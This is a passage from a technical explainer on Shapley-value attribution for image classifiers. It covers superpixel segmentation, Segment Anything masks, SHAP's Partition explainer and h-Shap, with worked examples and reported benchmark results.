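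The ranking is the same in this example, but the gap can grow when a model needs many superpixels at once. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If one superpixel contains the whole shape, LIME gives it 1 and all others 0, matching the Shapley values. If the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels and $\nu$ is large, LIME gives each of them about $1/2^{p-1}$, whereas each has a Shapley value of $1/p$. The shape therefore looks fainter in LIME's explanation as the segmentation gets finer. With five superpixels, the LIME scores add up to 5/16 and the Shapley values to 1.

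LIME and Kernel SHAP are both sensitive to where the superpixel borders fall. If a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel, that superpixel gets half the credit. For a model that only adds up weighted pixel values, the two methods give the same scores and don't have this problem, because a superpixel's score is then the sum of its pixels' contributions.

More superpixels also require more masked copies. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's scores converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their theorem requires rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by about 128. The bound is pessimistic, and users work with far smaller samples.

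### How segmentation algorithms draw regions

Most of the superpixels in this literature come from four algorithms. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes all four.

Quickshift, LIME's default, treats each pixel as a point in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position. It estimates how densely other points surround each one, then links every pixel to the nearest pixel in a denser neighbourhood. The links form a tree, and cutting those that exceed a maximum length splits the tree into superpixels.

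Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as its own segment. It goes through pairs of neighbouring pixels from the most to the least similar in colour or brightness. It merges their segments if the difference across the border is no larger than the differences inside each segment, plus an allowance that shrinks as the segment grows. A flat sky can become one huge segment while a patch of gravel ends up as dozens.

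SLIC is a local version of k-means clustering. The user asks for $k$ superpixels in an image of $N$ pixels, and the algorithm places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$. It moves each centre to the smoothest spot within a 3 by 3 window, so that no centre starts on an edge. Each pixel then joins the centre with the smallest distance

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

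where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in pixels and $m$ a compactness setting. Only centres within a window of side $2S$ around the pixel compete for it. The algorithm moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment until the centres hardly move. Stray pixels then join a neighbouring superpixel.

Suppose $S$ is 32, and a pixel lies 8 pixels from centre A with a colour difference of 12, and 24 pixels from centre B with a colour difference of 4. With $m = 10$, the distances are 12.3 to A and 8.5 to B, so the pixel joins B, which is closer in colour. With $m = 20$, the distances are 13 to A and 15.5 to B, so the pixel joins A. Raising the compactness $m$ turns ragged superpixels that follow colour edges into something close to a grid of squares.

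Compact Watershed treats a map of how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel as terrain, with sharp changes as high ground. Water rises from markers and fills the low areas first, and the basins meet along the ridges, which are usually the edges of objects. Unlike the standard watershed algorithm, the compact version also counts a pixel's distance from the marker, which keeps the basins similar in size.

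| Algorithm | Settings that shape the regions | Can the user choose the number? |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | kernel size, maximum link length, weight of colour against position | no |
| Felzenszwalb | scale of the allowance, minimum size | no |
| SLIC | number of centres, compactness | yes, approximately |
| Compact Watershed | number of markers, compactness | yes, one region per marker |

Quickshift has no setting for the number of superpixels, but users can control it indirectly, although Schallner and colleagues write that Quickshift offers no control over their number or size. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, adjusted its kernel size and maximum distance until it produced about as many segments as the other methods. At fixed settings, however, the number of players depends on the image, so 1,000 copies may be enough for one photograph but too few for another. *Explanation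 of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020) reports about 200 superpixels for a standard 224 by 224 image, over three times the average that Garreau and Mardaoui observed.

Kernel SHAP on SLIC superpixels is still a standard baseline. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, ran it with 50 superpixels on ImageNet photographs and three networks. It took 0.82 seconds per image and had an average insertion area of 0.74 and a deletion area of 0.22.

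### Square grids and transformer patches

A grid of squares needs no segmentation algorithm and gives every image the same number of players, all of equal size, but its borders don't follow the outlines of objects in the picture. This can matter if, for example, a model outputs 1 when the whole of an object is visible and 0 otherwise. With squares 16 pixels wide, an object 12 pixels wide may fit inside one square, which then scores 1. If the photograph is shifted by a few pixels, the object may straddle the corner where four squares meet, and each then scores 1/4. Superpixels that follow the object's outline would move with it.

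Squares are easier to justify for vision transformers, whose input tokens are square patches. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the players are patches, the explainer can hide one by blocking attention to its token, which *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* recommends over a fill colour. This is awkward with superpixels because their borders cut through patches. A token on a border would have to be half hidden, so the explainer has to fill in pixels instead.

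Patches are numerous, though. ViT-B/16 has 196, which form about $10^{59}$ coalitions, and merging them in blocks of four still leaves 49 players. A patch may also carry little evidence on its own. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024), which uses patches as players, warns that picking only those with high Shapley values can miss patches that help in combination, such as the background behind an aeroplane. It therefore also measures interactions between patches.

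### Segments from learned models

Colour and position are poor guides to object boundaries. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) point out that automatic superpixels can put parts of different objects into one region, especially in medical scans and in scenes where objects overlap. A little noise in the image can also shift the borders. Their method lets a person outline the important areas, such as a skin lesion, and runs an automatic algorithm separately inside and outside the outline.

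In 2023, Meta's Segment Anything model made it possible to produce such outlines automatically. It is a neural network, trained on a very large set of images, that draws a mask around each object or part it detects. In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) used these masks as the players of a Shapley game. They estimated the scores by running a ResNet-50 classifier on 50,000 random coalitions, which took more than 24 hours per image.

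To save time, Sun and colleagues trained a small substitute for the classifier, valid for one image only. Its input is a list of ones and zeros that records which masks are visible. A small network converts the list into the features that the classifier would have computed, and the classifier's unchanged final layer turns these into class probabilities. They trained the substitute on a limited number of runs of the real model, then used it for the 50,000 queries, which cut the time to about 245 seconds. For an image with 15 masks or fewer, an exact calculation would have needed fewer queries than the sampling, since 15 players form only 32,768 coalitions.

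On ImageNet, the method's insertion area was 83.4%, compared with 76.6% for LIME and 64.5% for Kernel SHAP, both on SLIC superpixels. Perhaps half of the lead over LIME came from the better substitute rather than the masks, because when Sun and colleagues kept the masks but used a linear substitute, the insertion area fell from 81.8% to 78.1%. Six graduate students also compared explanations of 200 images, with three of them judging each image. At least two agreed on 184 images, and on 137 of those they preferred the version with Segment Anything masks. This is evidence that the explanations are readable, but the students could not know what the classifier used.

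*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) extended the idea to models that answer in text. It runs an object detector, then Segment Anything, and treats each detected object as a player. The newer *SAM 3* (2025) finds every instance of a concept that the user names, such as "yellow school bus", so a user could choose the players by listing concepts.

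### Overlapping masks and uncovered pixels

Shapley's formula assumes that each player can be added or removed independently of the others. Superpixels and patches meet this condition because each pixel belongs to exactly one of them. Segment Anything masks do not, because they can overlap, as *Less is More* (2025) notes. The model may produce one mask for a car and another for its wheel, or two nearly identical masks for the same fish, and it may leave parts of the background unmasked.

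If masks overlap, the explainer needs a rule for when to show the pixels they share, and the choice affects the scores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if both a fish and the water are visible, and 0 otherwise. With one mask for each, both score 1/2. Now suppose the segmentation returns the fish twice. If the explainer shows a pixel when any visible mask covers it, either copy of the fish is enough, so each copy scores 1/6 and the water scores 2/3. If it shows a pixel only when all the masks that cover it are visible, all three players are necessary and each scores 1/3. The duplicate adds no information about the classifier, but it lowers the fish's total from 1/2 to 1/3 under the first rule and raises it to 2/3 under the second.

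Pixels that no mask covers cause a different error. Suppose only the head and tail have masks in the goldfish picture. If the water always stays visible, the head scores 0.45 and the tail 0.35. These add up to 0.8, but they include the 0.1 that belonged to the water. If the water always stays hidden, the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, and the explanation accounts for only 0.5 of the 0.8.

Researchers have handled overlaps in several ways. *LCE* discards the smaller of two masks if they overlap by more than 90%, which removes duplicates but leaves partial overlaps. *Less is More* cuts overlapping masks into smaller pieces that don't overlap. Prabhakaran and colleagues allow overlaps, and their players are nested shapes drawn around bright and dark areas of the image. A pixel stays visible if any visible shape contains it, and pixels outside all the shapes are never masked. The heatmap colours each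 pixel by the total score of the shapes that contain it, which combines evidence from several scales.

Knab and colleagues turn the overlaps into a hierarchy. Their method, DSEG-LIME, discards masks of fewer than 500 pixels. For each remaining pair it calculates the fraction of one mask that lies inside the other,

$$\frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|},$$

and uses these fractions to make small masks the children of the larger masks that contain them, such as clothing under a person. Only the masks at the top level become players at first. Each uncovered pixel goes to the nearest of them, so the players end up disjoint and fill the image. This repairs the game at some cost to the outlines, since a mask that fitted an airliner exactly may now include some sky. LIME then scores the segments. If the user asks for more detail, the method adds the children of the highest-scoring segments and runs LIME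 again.

Knab and colleagues tested DSEG-LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with an average of 21 segments each. Removing the highlighted segments changed the classifier's prediction for 72 of the photographs, compared with 33 to 44 for the four older algorithms. Showing only the highlighted segments preserved the prediction for 77, slightly fewer than Watershed's 79. DSEG-LIME's explanations were also somewhat larger (0.17 on the study's measure of size, compared with 0.12 to 0.15), and deleting a larger area is more likely to change a prediction. The 87 participants in a user study rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, and the next best algorithm 3.25. The advantage was smaller for a ResNet classifier, and Knab and colleagues caution that older algorithms may do better on images that take specialist knowledge to segment.

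### Segments that cannot be refined

A region with a good outline can still be a poor player. *Less is More* warns that pixels within one meaningful region may affect the model differently, or even in opposite directions. If one half of a region raises the class probability by 0.3 and the other half lowers it by 0.3, the region as a whole can score zero.

Rashid and colleagues consider the main limitation of LIME and similar methods to be that they cannot refine a poor segmentation. These methods segment the image before computing scores, and they don't use the scores to correct the segmentation. A user who suspects a problem can start again with smaller segments, but this requires a larger sample and spreads the credit for each object over more pieces, even where the first segmentation was adequate. DSEG-LIME's second round partly addresses this by dividing only the segments that matter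 most. But it can divide them only along outlines that Segment Anything has already drawn, and because it chooses them by score, it is likely to leave a region whole when the effects of its two halves cancel out.

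## SHAP's Partition explainer, from 2020

With fixed superpixels, the user must choose how finely to divide the image before knowing which regions matter. The Partition explainer (2020) starts with the whole input as one group and divides it step by step, following a hierarchy in which every group splits into two smaller ones. It uses most of its model runs on the groups that affect the output most. It is the default explainer for images and text in the SHAP library, the software that accompanies Lundberg and Lee's method.

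### Splitting one group at a time

The explainer first runs the model on the fully masked input and on the complete input. The difference between the two outputs is the credit it has to divide. It then splits the input into two halves and runs the model on each half alone. Each half's score is the average of two marginal contributions: how much the output rises when the half is added to the fully masked input, and how much it rises when the half is added to the other half.

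To go deeper, the explainer treats each of these contributions as a separate task. A task consists of a group $G$, a set $Q$ of parts outside $G$ that stay visible, and a weight. Splitting $G$ into $G_1$ and $G_2$ takes two more runs, which give $v(Q \cup G_1)$ and $v(Q \cup G_2)$. The split creates four new tasks, each with half the old task's weight: $G_1$ with its sibling hidden, $G_1$ with its sibling visible, and the same pair for $G_2$. When a task's group is a leaf, meaning it has no children, the explainer multiplies the leaf's marginal contribution by the task's weight and adds the result to the leaf's score.

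Rashid and colleagues write the procedure as a single recursive formula, which they had not found in any earlier publication. For a player $i$ that belongs to $G_1$ whenever $G$ splits,

$$\Omega_i(Q, G) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\, G_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q \cup G_2,\, G_1) & \text{if } G \text{ has children } G_1 \text{ and } G_2,\\[6pt] \dfrac{v(Q \cup G) - v(Q)}{|G|} & \text{if } G \text{ has no children.} \end{cases}$$

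The calculation starts with $Q$ empty and $G$ equal to the whole input. The explainer works through the groups and updates each group's members together, because applying the formula to each pixel separately would repeat many model runs.

### A tree with four leaves

Suppose the hierarchy for the goldfish picture first separates the fish from the water, then the head from the tail and the upper water from the lower water. The full picture scores 0.8 and the masked one 0, as before. The explainer makes five splits.

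| Group it splits | Visible outside the group | Outputs of the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| whole picture | nothing | fish 0.5, water 0 |
| fish | nothing | head 0.2, tail 0.1 |
| fish | water | with head 0.2, with tail 0.1 |
| water | nothing | upper 0, lower 0 |
| water | fish | with upper 0.7, with lower 0.5 |

Each leaf now has four marginal contributions, all with weight 1/4.

| Leaf | All else hidden | Only its sibling visible | Only the other pair visible | All else visible | Score |
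|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| head | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.375 |
| tail | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.275 |
| upper water | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| lower water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The scores add up to 0.8, and those for the head and tail match the Owen values computed earlier. The explainer made 12 runs, including the first two. Four players form 16 coalitions, but it skipped the four that pair one part of the fish with one part of the water.

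The fish's total of 0.65 and the water's total of 0.15 were final after the first split. Dividing a group further only distributes its credit among its members, because the four new tasks always add up to the contribution they replace. The scores therefore add up to the right amount even if the explainer stops early.

### What an exact answer costs

A split takes two runs and creates four tasks, so each level of a balanced tree has four times as many tasks as the one above it. If $a(d)$ is the number of runs beyond the first two for a tree of depth $d$, then $a(0) = 0$ and $a(d) = 4a(d-1) + 2$. Adding up the levels gives

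$$a(d) = 2\,(1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^{d-1}) = \frac{2\,(4^d - 1)}{3}.$$

| Depth | Leaves | Runs beyond the first two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 170 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 699,050 |

Rashid and colleagues state the same recurrence, but their closed formula has $d-1$ in place of $d$, so it gives only 42 runs for 16 leaves and none for a single split.

The cost is exponential in the depth of the tree. SHAP's documentation describes it as quadratic in the number of features, which is also correct. A balanced tree of depth $d$ has $n = 2^d$ leaves, so $4^d = n^2$ and the cost is $2(n^2-1)/3$ runs. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves and roughly quadruples the number of runs.

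The saving depends on the tree being balanced. Fulop (2024), in the master's thesis *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, points out that a binary tree never produces the same mask twice. If every split separates one feature from the rest, the explainer runs the model on every coalition. With 16 features, that takes 65,536 runs, compared with 172 for a balanced tree, and the scores are still not Shapley values.

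Even quadratic growth makes scoring single pixels impractical. Repeatedly halving a 224 by 224 image down to its pixels and scoring them exactly would take about 1.9 billion runs, or 22 days at a thousand runs a second. The explainer almost always stops early, so the order in which it splits groups affects the result.

### Which group it splits next

Rashid and colleagues give two descriptions of the order in which the explainer splits groups. In their main text, it first splits the group whose members have the largest total score. In their pseudocode, it takes the task with the largest weight. Weights halve at every level, so it finishes each level before starting the next.

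The code in an older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py* follows neither rule. It ranks each task by the absolute size of its marginal contribution multiplied by its weight, and splits the highest-ranking task first. A region that lowers the class probability by 0.4 therefore gets the same priority as one that raises it by 0.4. If the user asks about several classes at once, the code ranks by the largest effect on any of them. It takes tasks from the queue in batches, so it may split a few lower-ranking tasks before it has the results of the higher-ranking ones. It breaks ties at random. The current documentation still lists the function that runs this search, with the same arguments, but does not describe the order in which it splits tasks.

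The code ranks tasks, and the same region can appear in several tasks with different surroundings. After the first split of the goldfish picture, the fish has a rank of 0.4 with the water visible (half of 0.8) and 0.25 with the water hidden (half of 0.5). The water has a rank of 0.15 with the fish visible and 0 with the fish hidden. The explainer may therefore split the fish with one set of surroundings and leave it whole with the other.

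This rule does not fully solve the problem of regions whose halves cancel out. If the halves cancel no matter what else is visible, all the region's tasks rank at zero and go to the back of the queue. With a limited budget, the explainer will probably never evaluate the halves separately. A user who started with smaller superpixels would have seen the effect of each half.

### When the budget runs out

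SHAP's default limit in this code is 500 runs, including the first two. That is enough to expand a balanced tree completely to depth 4, which takes 172 runs, but not to depth 5, which takes 684. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, depth 4 corresponds to 16 squares of 56 by 56 pixels.

The explainer can split some regions more finely by leaving others whole. An exact score for one region at depth $d$ requires splitting each larger group that contains it in every possible setting, which takes $2^{d+1}$ runs. A budget of 500 runs therefore allows an exact score for a region at depth 7, such as a rectangle of 14 by 28 pixels, but not at depth 8, which takes 512. In a default heatmap, the explainer only partly computes the scores of smaller blocks.

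When the budget runs out, the credit for each unfinished task stays on its group, which is an internal node of the tree. The explainer then divides this credit among the branches below in proportion to their size, so every pixel in the group receives an equal share. If a block of 100 pixels has 0.2 left over, each pixel receives 0.002. The block appears in the heatmap as a rectangle of uniform color, even if only a few of its pixels matter.

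With a budget of six runs for the goldfish picture, the explainer can make two splits after the initial pair of runs. It first splits the whole picture, then the fish with the water visible. The second split gives the head 0.225 and the tail 0.175. The explainer has no runs left to split the fish with the water hidden, so it divides that task's 0.25 equally, adding 0.125 each to the head and tail. It also divides the water's 0.15 equally between the water's two halves.

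By default, the explainer evaluates each half of a split with its sibling hidden and with its sibling visible. The `fixed_context` option reduces the number of runs by keeping the sibling either always hidden or always visible. Each split then creates two tasks instead of four, and the interaction between the halves stays on the group as leftover credit. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of leaves, with 2,048 runs for 1,024 leaves.

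| Procedure | Runs | Head | Tail | Upper water | Lower water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 12 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| budget of six | 6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| sibling always hidden | 8 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| sibling always visible | 8 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.175 | −0.025 |

The totals for the fish and the water are right in every row, but the division within each can be wrong. When the sibling is always visible, the lower water gets a negative score, although revealing it did not lower the output in any run. This happens because the explainer subtracts the interaction equally from both halves, and the lower water's contribution was smaller than the amount subtracted from it.

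Users can check for leftover credit in `hierarchical_values`, which the explainer returns alongside the final scores. It holds the scores from before the explainer passed the credit down. A nonzero entry for a group means that at least some of its members' credit comes from even spreading. Users can also keep a group whole by giving it a negative distance in the table that defines the tree. This could be useful for an outlined lesion that a doctor wants to treat as one unit.

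### The default tree and masks for images

For images, SHAP builds the tree by repeatedly cutting rectangles in half across their longer side, down to single pixels. Its documentation calls these cuts axis-aligned splits. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph becomes two rectangles, then four squares of 112 by 112 pixels, and so on. The tree depends only on the size of the image, not on what it shows.

The user chooses whether to replace the hidden rectangles with fixed values, a blur of adjustable width, or the output of one of two inpainting methods, which fill the hidden area from its surroundings. Each option must fill very large gaps, because the first split hides half of the image at a time.

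Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, where the first two cuts cross, so the explainer has to compare fragments of the object from the start. The position of the cuts can also change the scores of an object's parts. Suppose the tree divides a strip of four squares into a left pair and a right pair, and the model outputs 1 if the whole of a three-square object is visible and 0 otherwise. If the object covers the first three squares, its parts score 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 from left to right. If it moves one square to the right, they score 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The model gives the same output for both images, but the highest score moves from the right end of the object to the left end.

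SHAP's documentation presents grouping correlated features as an advantage. The explainer fixes a group's total using only runs in which the group is entirely visible or entirely hidden, so the model's output on a partly hidden group does not affect the total. This is attractive for images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. However, it helps only if the tree keeps correlated pixels together, and the axis-aligned tree's first split separates neighbouring pixels on either side of the midline.

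As with a single level of groups, the choice of tree does not affect the scores if the model has no interactions beyond pairs.

### Why SHAP prefers other explainers for tables

For tables, SHAP's default is the Exact explainer or the Permutation explainer, depending on the number of features. The Exact explainer runs the model on all the coalitions it needs, and the Permutation explainer averages over orders of arrival. According to SHAP's example notebook *Partition explainer*, the Partition explainer often leaves credit on internal nodes. The developers consider this reasonable for images and text, where a group is a continuous piece of the input, but often undesirable for tables.

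Suppose a lending model uses an applicant's income and ignores age, but the tree groups the two because they are correlated. If the group still has an attribution of 0.3 when the evaluation budget runs out, income and age get 0.15 each, and a reader would conclude that the model uses age. In an image, the same error gives some attribution to a patch of water next to a fin, and the reader still looks in roughly the right place. Both cases violate the axiom that a player without influence gets zero, but the error is more misleading in a table because each column has its own meaning.

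The Exact and Permutation explainers can follow the same tree without leaving credit on internal nodes. With unlimited runs, all three explainers give the same answer, so the developers' advice against the Partition explainer applies only when runs are limited.

A later notebook, SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, applies the explainer to a model that predicts house prices from eight features, and describes the scores as a good estimate of Shapley values. It argues that the explainer measures each feature's contribution with all other features hidden and with all of them visible, and that these two numbers bound the feature's score. The two numbers do not always bound the Shapley value, though. In the earlier model that needs any two of three features, each feature adds nothing when the other two are both hidden or both visible, yet its Shapley value is 1/3. The scores may well be close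 to Shapley values for the housing model, but the notebook's argument does not guarantee this for an image classifier.

### Owen values or Winter values

SHAP's documentation calls the Partition explainer's results Owen values. Fulop argues that this name is wrong because the explainer's groups are nested, while Owen's formula covers only one level of grouping. In Fulop's account, the explainer computes a special case of Winter values in which every group has exactly two parts. Fulop suspects the confusion arose because game theorists often describe Winter values as recursive Owen values.

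The difference affects the scores once a tree has enough levels. In the earlier model that needs all four features, the nested tree gave $d$ 1/2, $c$ 1/4, and $a$ and $b$ 1/8 each. Owen's formula for the groups {$a$, $b$, $c$} and {$d$} also gives $d$ 1/2, but it gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ 1/6 each. In the goldfish example with four leaves, the two values agree because the tree has only one level of groups between the whole picture and the leaves. Fulop's name is therefore more precise, although "recursive Owen values" is also accurate because Owen sketched the nested case himself.

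Fulop's proposal also included a new explainer for trees whose groups can have more than two children. The user writes the hierarchy as a nested list of names, such as a "location" group containing latitude and longitude. For each feature, the explainer collects every combination of visible siblings at each level, multiplies these combinations across the levels, and runs the model once on each distinct mask. A group with $K$ children requires on the order of $2^K$ combinations at its level. Unlike the Partition explainer, Fulop's version cannot stop early and spread the remaining credit. Long paths through the tree also use a lot of memory. The explainer suits tables with a few dozen features better than images with thousands of pixels.

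The SHAP developers accepted the code. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, CoalitionExplainer arrived in version 0.48.0 in June 2025, and a release that October improved its guidance for users and fixed how it builds trees. The California notebook tests it on 99 districts. With a flat hierarchy, it reproduced the exact Shapley values but took 24.8 seconds, compared with 10.1 for the Exact explainer. With the Partition explainer's binary tree, it reproduced that explainer's scores but took 5.0 seconds, compared with 2.1 for the Partition explainer.

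The new name has been adopted less widely. The California notebook notes that recursive Owen values are "also sometimes called Winter values", but the Partition explainer's documentation still uses only Owen's name. SHAP's *API Reference* lists the Partition explainer but not the CoalitionExplainer.

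## h-Shap: recursive search for the relevant regions, from 2021

The Partition explainer uses most of its runs to test each region with different parts of the rest of the image visible. h-Shap, short for Hierarchical Shap, tests each region only with everything else masked, and stops exploring a region if its score is too low. Teneggi and colleagues designed it to find small pieces of evidence in large images, such as one infected cell in a blood smear. It won a best paper award at a 2021 workshop on machine learning in healthcare, according to its code page, Sulam Group's *h-Shap*. The journal article followed in 2022.

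### Four quadrants at a time

The explainer cuts the image into four quadrants and treats them as the players of a Shapley game. It runs the model on all 16 coalitions and computes the four scores exactly. It discards every quadrant with a score at or below a threshold $\tau$ and cuts each of the others into four smaller quadrants. Each set of four forms the players of a new game, in which everything outside their parent quadrant stays masked. The search stops at a minimum block size $s$, which the user chooses.

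The final map gives each pixel in the surviving blocks the value $1/|L|$, where $L$ is the set of all such pixels, and gives every other pixel zero. It does not show the scores from these games.

Suppose a picture is a 4 by 4 grid of squares, and a classifier outputs 1 if at least one cross is visible and 0 otherwise. Two squares in the top-left quadrant and one in the bottom-right contain a cross. With a threshold of zero, h-Shap computes Shapley values for three games.

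| Players | Scores |
|---|---|
| quadrants of the picture | top left 1/2, bottom right 1/2, others 0 |
| squares in the top-left quadrant | squares with a cross 1/2 each, others 0 |
| squares in the bottom-right quadrant | square with a cross 1, others 0 |

Three squares remain, so each gets 1/3. These are the exact Shapley values for the 16 squares, and h-Shap found them in 48 runs instead of 65,536. The Partition explainer's recursive Owen values would be 1/2 for the cross that is alone in its quadrant and 1/4 for each of the other two, because the two quadrants must get equal totals. h-Shap avoids this by using the games only to decide where to search.

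### Why the result can be exact

h-Shap assumes that the model outputs 1 if at least one relevant feature is visible and 0 otherwise, which is a logical OR. This assumption is common in multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which a collection gets a positive label if any of its items is positive. For example, a blood smear counts as infected if it contains at least one infected cell.

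Under this assumption, a quadrant without relevant pixels never changes the output, so its Shapley value is zero by the dummy axiom. A quadrant with relevant pixels raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added before the other relevant quadrants. If $m$ of the four are relevant, each has a Shapley value of $1/m$. With a threshold of zero, the search keeps exactly the quadrants that contain a relevant pixel. Masking the rest of the image doesn't change this result, because one relevant pixel is enough to produce an output of 1.

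If the search continues down to single pixels, it finds all $k$ relevant ones. They are interchangeable, so by the symmetry and efficiency axioms, each has a Shapley value of $1/k$, which is also its score in the final map.

In such a model, a relevant quadrant always scores at least 1/4, so any threshold from zero up to just below 1/4 gives the same map. The explainer could even do without Shapley values by showing the model each quadrant alone and keeping those with an output of 1, which takes four runs per game instead of 16. The extra runs are useful when a real network's outputs are noisy, because the score averages several contributions.

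Teneggi and colleagues argue that a trained classifier roughly satisfies the assumption if the true labels follow the OR rule and the classifier predicts them well. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the assumption concerns heavily masked images and a test set contains complete ones. A network could label nearly every smear correctly and still fail to recognise an infected cell without its surroundings.

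h-Shap replaces hidden pixels with their average over the training images. In general, this gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs over random fills only if the model is linear and the features are independent. Teneggi and colleagues point out that the OR rule makes linearity unnecessary, because the output is close to 1 whenever a relevant feature is visible, whatever the fill. However, the fill must not look like the object.

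### The number of runs

A search for one relevant leaf passes through at most $\log_\gamma n$ games, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $\gamma$ the number of parts in each cut. Each game takes $2^\gamma$ runs. For $k$ relevant leaves, the total is at most

$$2^\gamma\, k \log_\gamma n.$$

A 1,024 by 1,024 image has $4^{10}$ pixels. If only one is relevant, h-Shap needs at most 16 × 10 = 160 model runs to find it. Reusing stored results reduces this to 142, because every game includes the fully masked image, and the model has already run on each parent quadrant alone in the previous game. The Partition explainer's calculation works for any model, but the number of runs it needs grows quadratically with the number of pixels, and scoring every pixel exactly would take about $7 \times 10^{11}$ runs.

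The bound is loose when many pixels are relevant, because it counts the whole path to each pixel separately, even though neighbouring pixels share most of their paths. If every pixel in this image is relevant, the bound is 168 million runs, but the search requires 349,525 games, which take 5.6 million runs.

Teneggi and colleagues also calculate the expected size of the search when each pixel is relevant with probability $\rho$, independently of the others. They give a recurrence for the number of blocks the search visits, and expanding it yields

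$$1 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{\log_\gamma n} \gamma^\ell \left[1 - (1-\rho)^{n/\gamma^\ell}\right].$$

There are $\gamma^\ell$ blocks at level $\ell$, and the term in brackets is the probability that a block contains at least one relevant pixel. If the same image has ten relevant pixels on average, the explainer evaluates about 81 games and needs about 1,300 runs. Relevant pixels in real images tend to cluster, which should reduce the number of runs further.

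### Absolute and relative thresholds

Real networks often give slightly positive scores to quadrants that contain nothing relevant, so with a threshold of zero, the search continues into the background. The user can set a higher threshold in two ways.

An absolute threshold is a fixed number, such as 0.05. The explainer can apply it as soon as it has solved a game, so it can follow one branch to the end before starting another. A relative threshold is a percentile, such as the 70th, of all the scores at the same level, so the explainer must finish that level before it can calculate the threshold.

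A relative threshold adapts to the size of the scores, but it may discard relevant regions. Suppose three quadrants contain an infected cell and score 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, while the fourth scores 0. With linear interpolation, the 70th percentile is 0.333, so a threshold set there keeps only one of the three infected quadrants. If all three had scored exactly 1/3, it would have kept them all.

The opposite error can occur when scores are tied at zero. The published pseudocode for the relative version keeps blocks whose score equals the threshold. If two of eight blocks are relevant and the other six score exactly zero, the 70th percentile is zero, so the search keeps all eight.

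### Stopping at larger blocks

Users may not want a score for every pixel, and stopping earlier saves runs. Teneggi and colleagues measure what this costs in accuracy by the cosine similarity between the exact Shapley map $\Phi$ and h-Shap's map $\hat\Phi$. It is 1 if the two maps are proportional and 0 if they highlight entirely different pixels. With $s$ pixels per leaf and $k$ relevant pixels, the OR assumption guarantees

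$$\frac{\langle \Phi, \hat\Phi \rangle}{\|\Phi\|\,\|\hat\Phi\|} \ge \max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}},\ \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right\}.$$

The proof shows that the similarity equals $\sqrt{k/(\ell s)}$, where $\ell$ is the number of surviving leaves and $k/(\ell s)$ is the share of the highlighted area that is relevant. This share is smallest when every relevant pixel lies in a different leaf. With leaves of 8 by 8 pixels, the similarity can be as low as 1/8. If there are 48 relevant pixels, all in one leaf, it is 0.87.

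### Crosses, malaria and traffic lights

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks where a positive label depends on a visible object. In the first, they generated images of small shapes in different colours, and the network had to detect whether any shape was a cross. In the second, it had to detect trophozoites, one of the cell types that indicate malaria, in blood smears. In the third, it had to detect a green traffic light in daytime photographs taken from a car.

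| | Crosses | Malaria | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 100 × 120 | 1,200 × 1,600 | 960 × 1,280 |
| Training images | 5,000 | 1,088 | 12,775 |
| Network's test accuracy | over 99% | about 94% | about 93% |
| Images explained | 600 | 107 | 300 |

Half of the 600 cross images contained one cross and half contained six. For the other two tasks, the researchers explained only images that the network had correctly classified as positive. They compared h-Shap with LIME, the Partition explainer, GradientExplainer, and DeepExplainer. The last two are SHAP explainers for neural networks that approximate Shapley values for single pixels.

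They scored each map by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map highlights. For example, if a map highlights 60 pixels and 30 of them lie on a 40-pixel object, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.6.

In these results from 2021 and 2022, h-Shap had the highest F1 scores and the shortest runtimes in all three tasks. Teneggi and colleagues summarise the plotted differences in orders of magnitude, reporting that h-Shap was almost 100 times faster than the other Shapley-based methods and had an F1 score more than 10 times higher. They ran it with an absolute threshold of zero and with a relative threshold at the 70th percentile, and found the relative one faster and better at removing noise. The number of crosses in an image did not affect h-Shap's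 accuracy, but the other methods did worse when there was only one.

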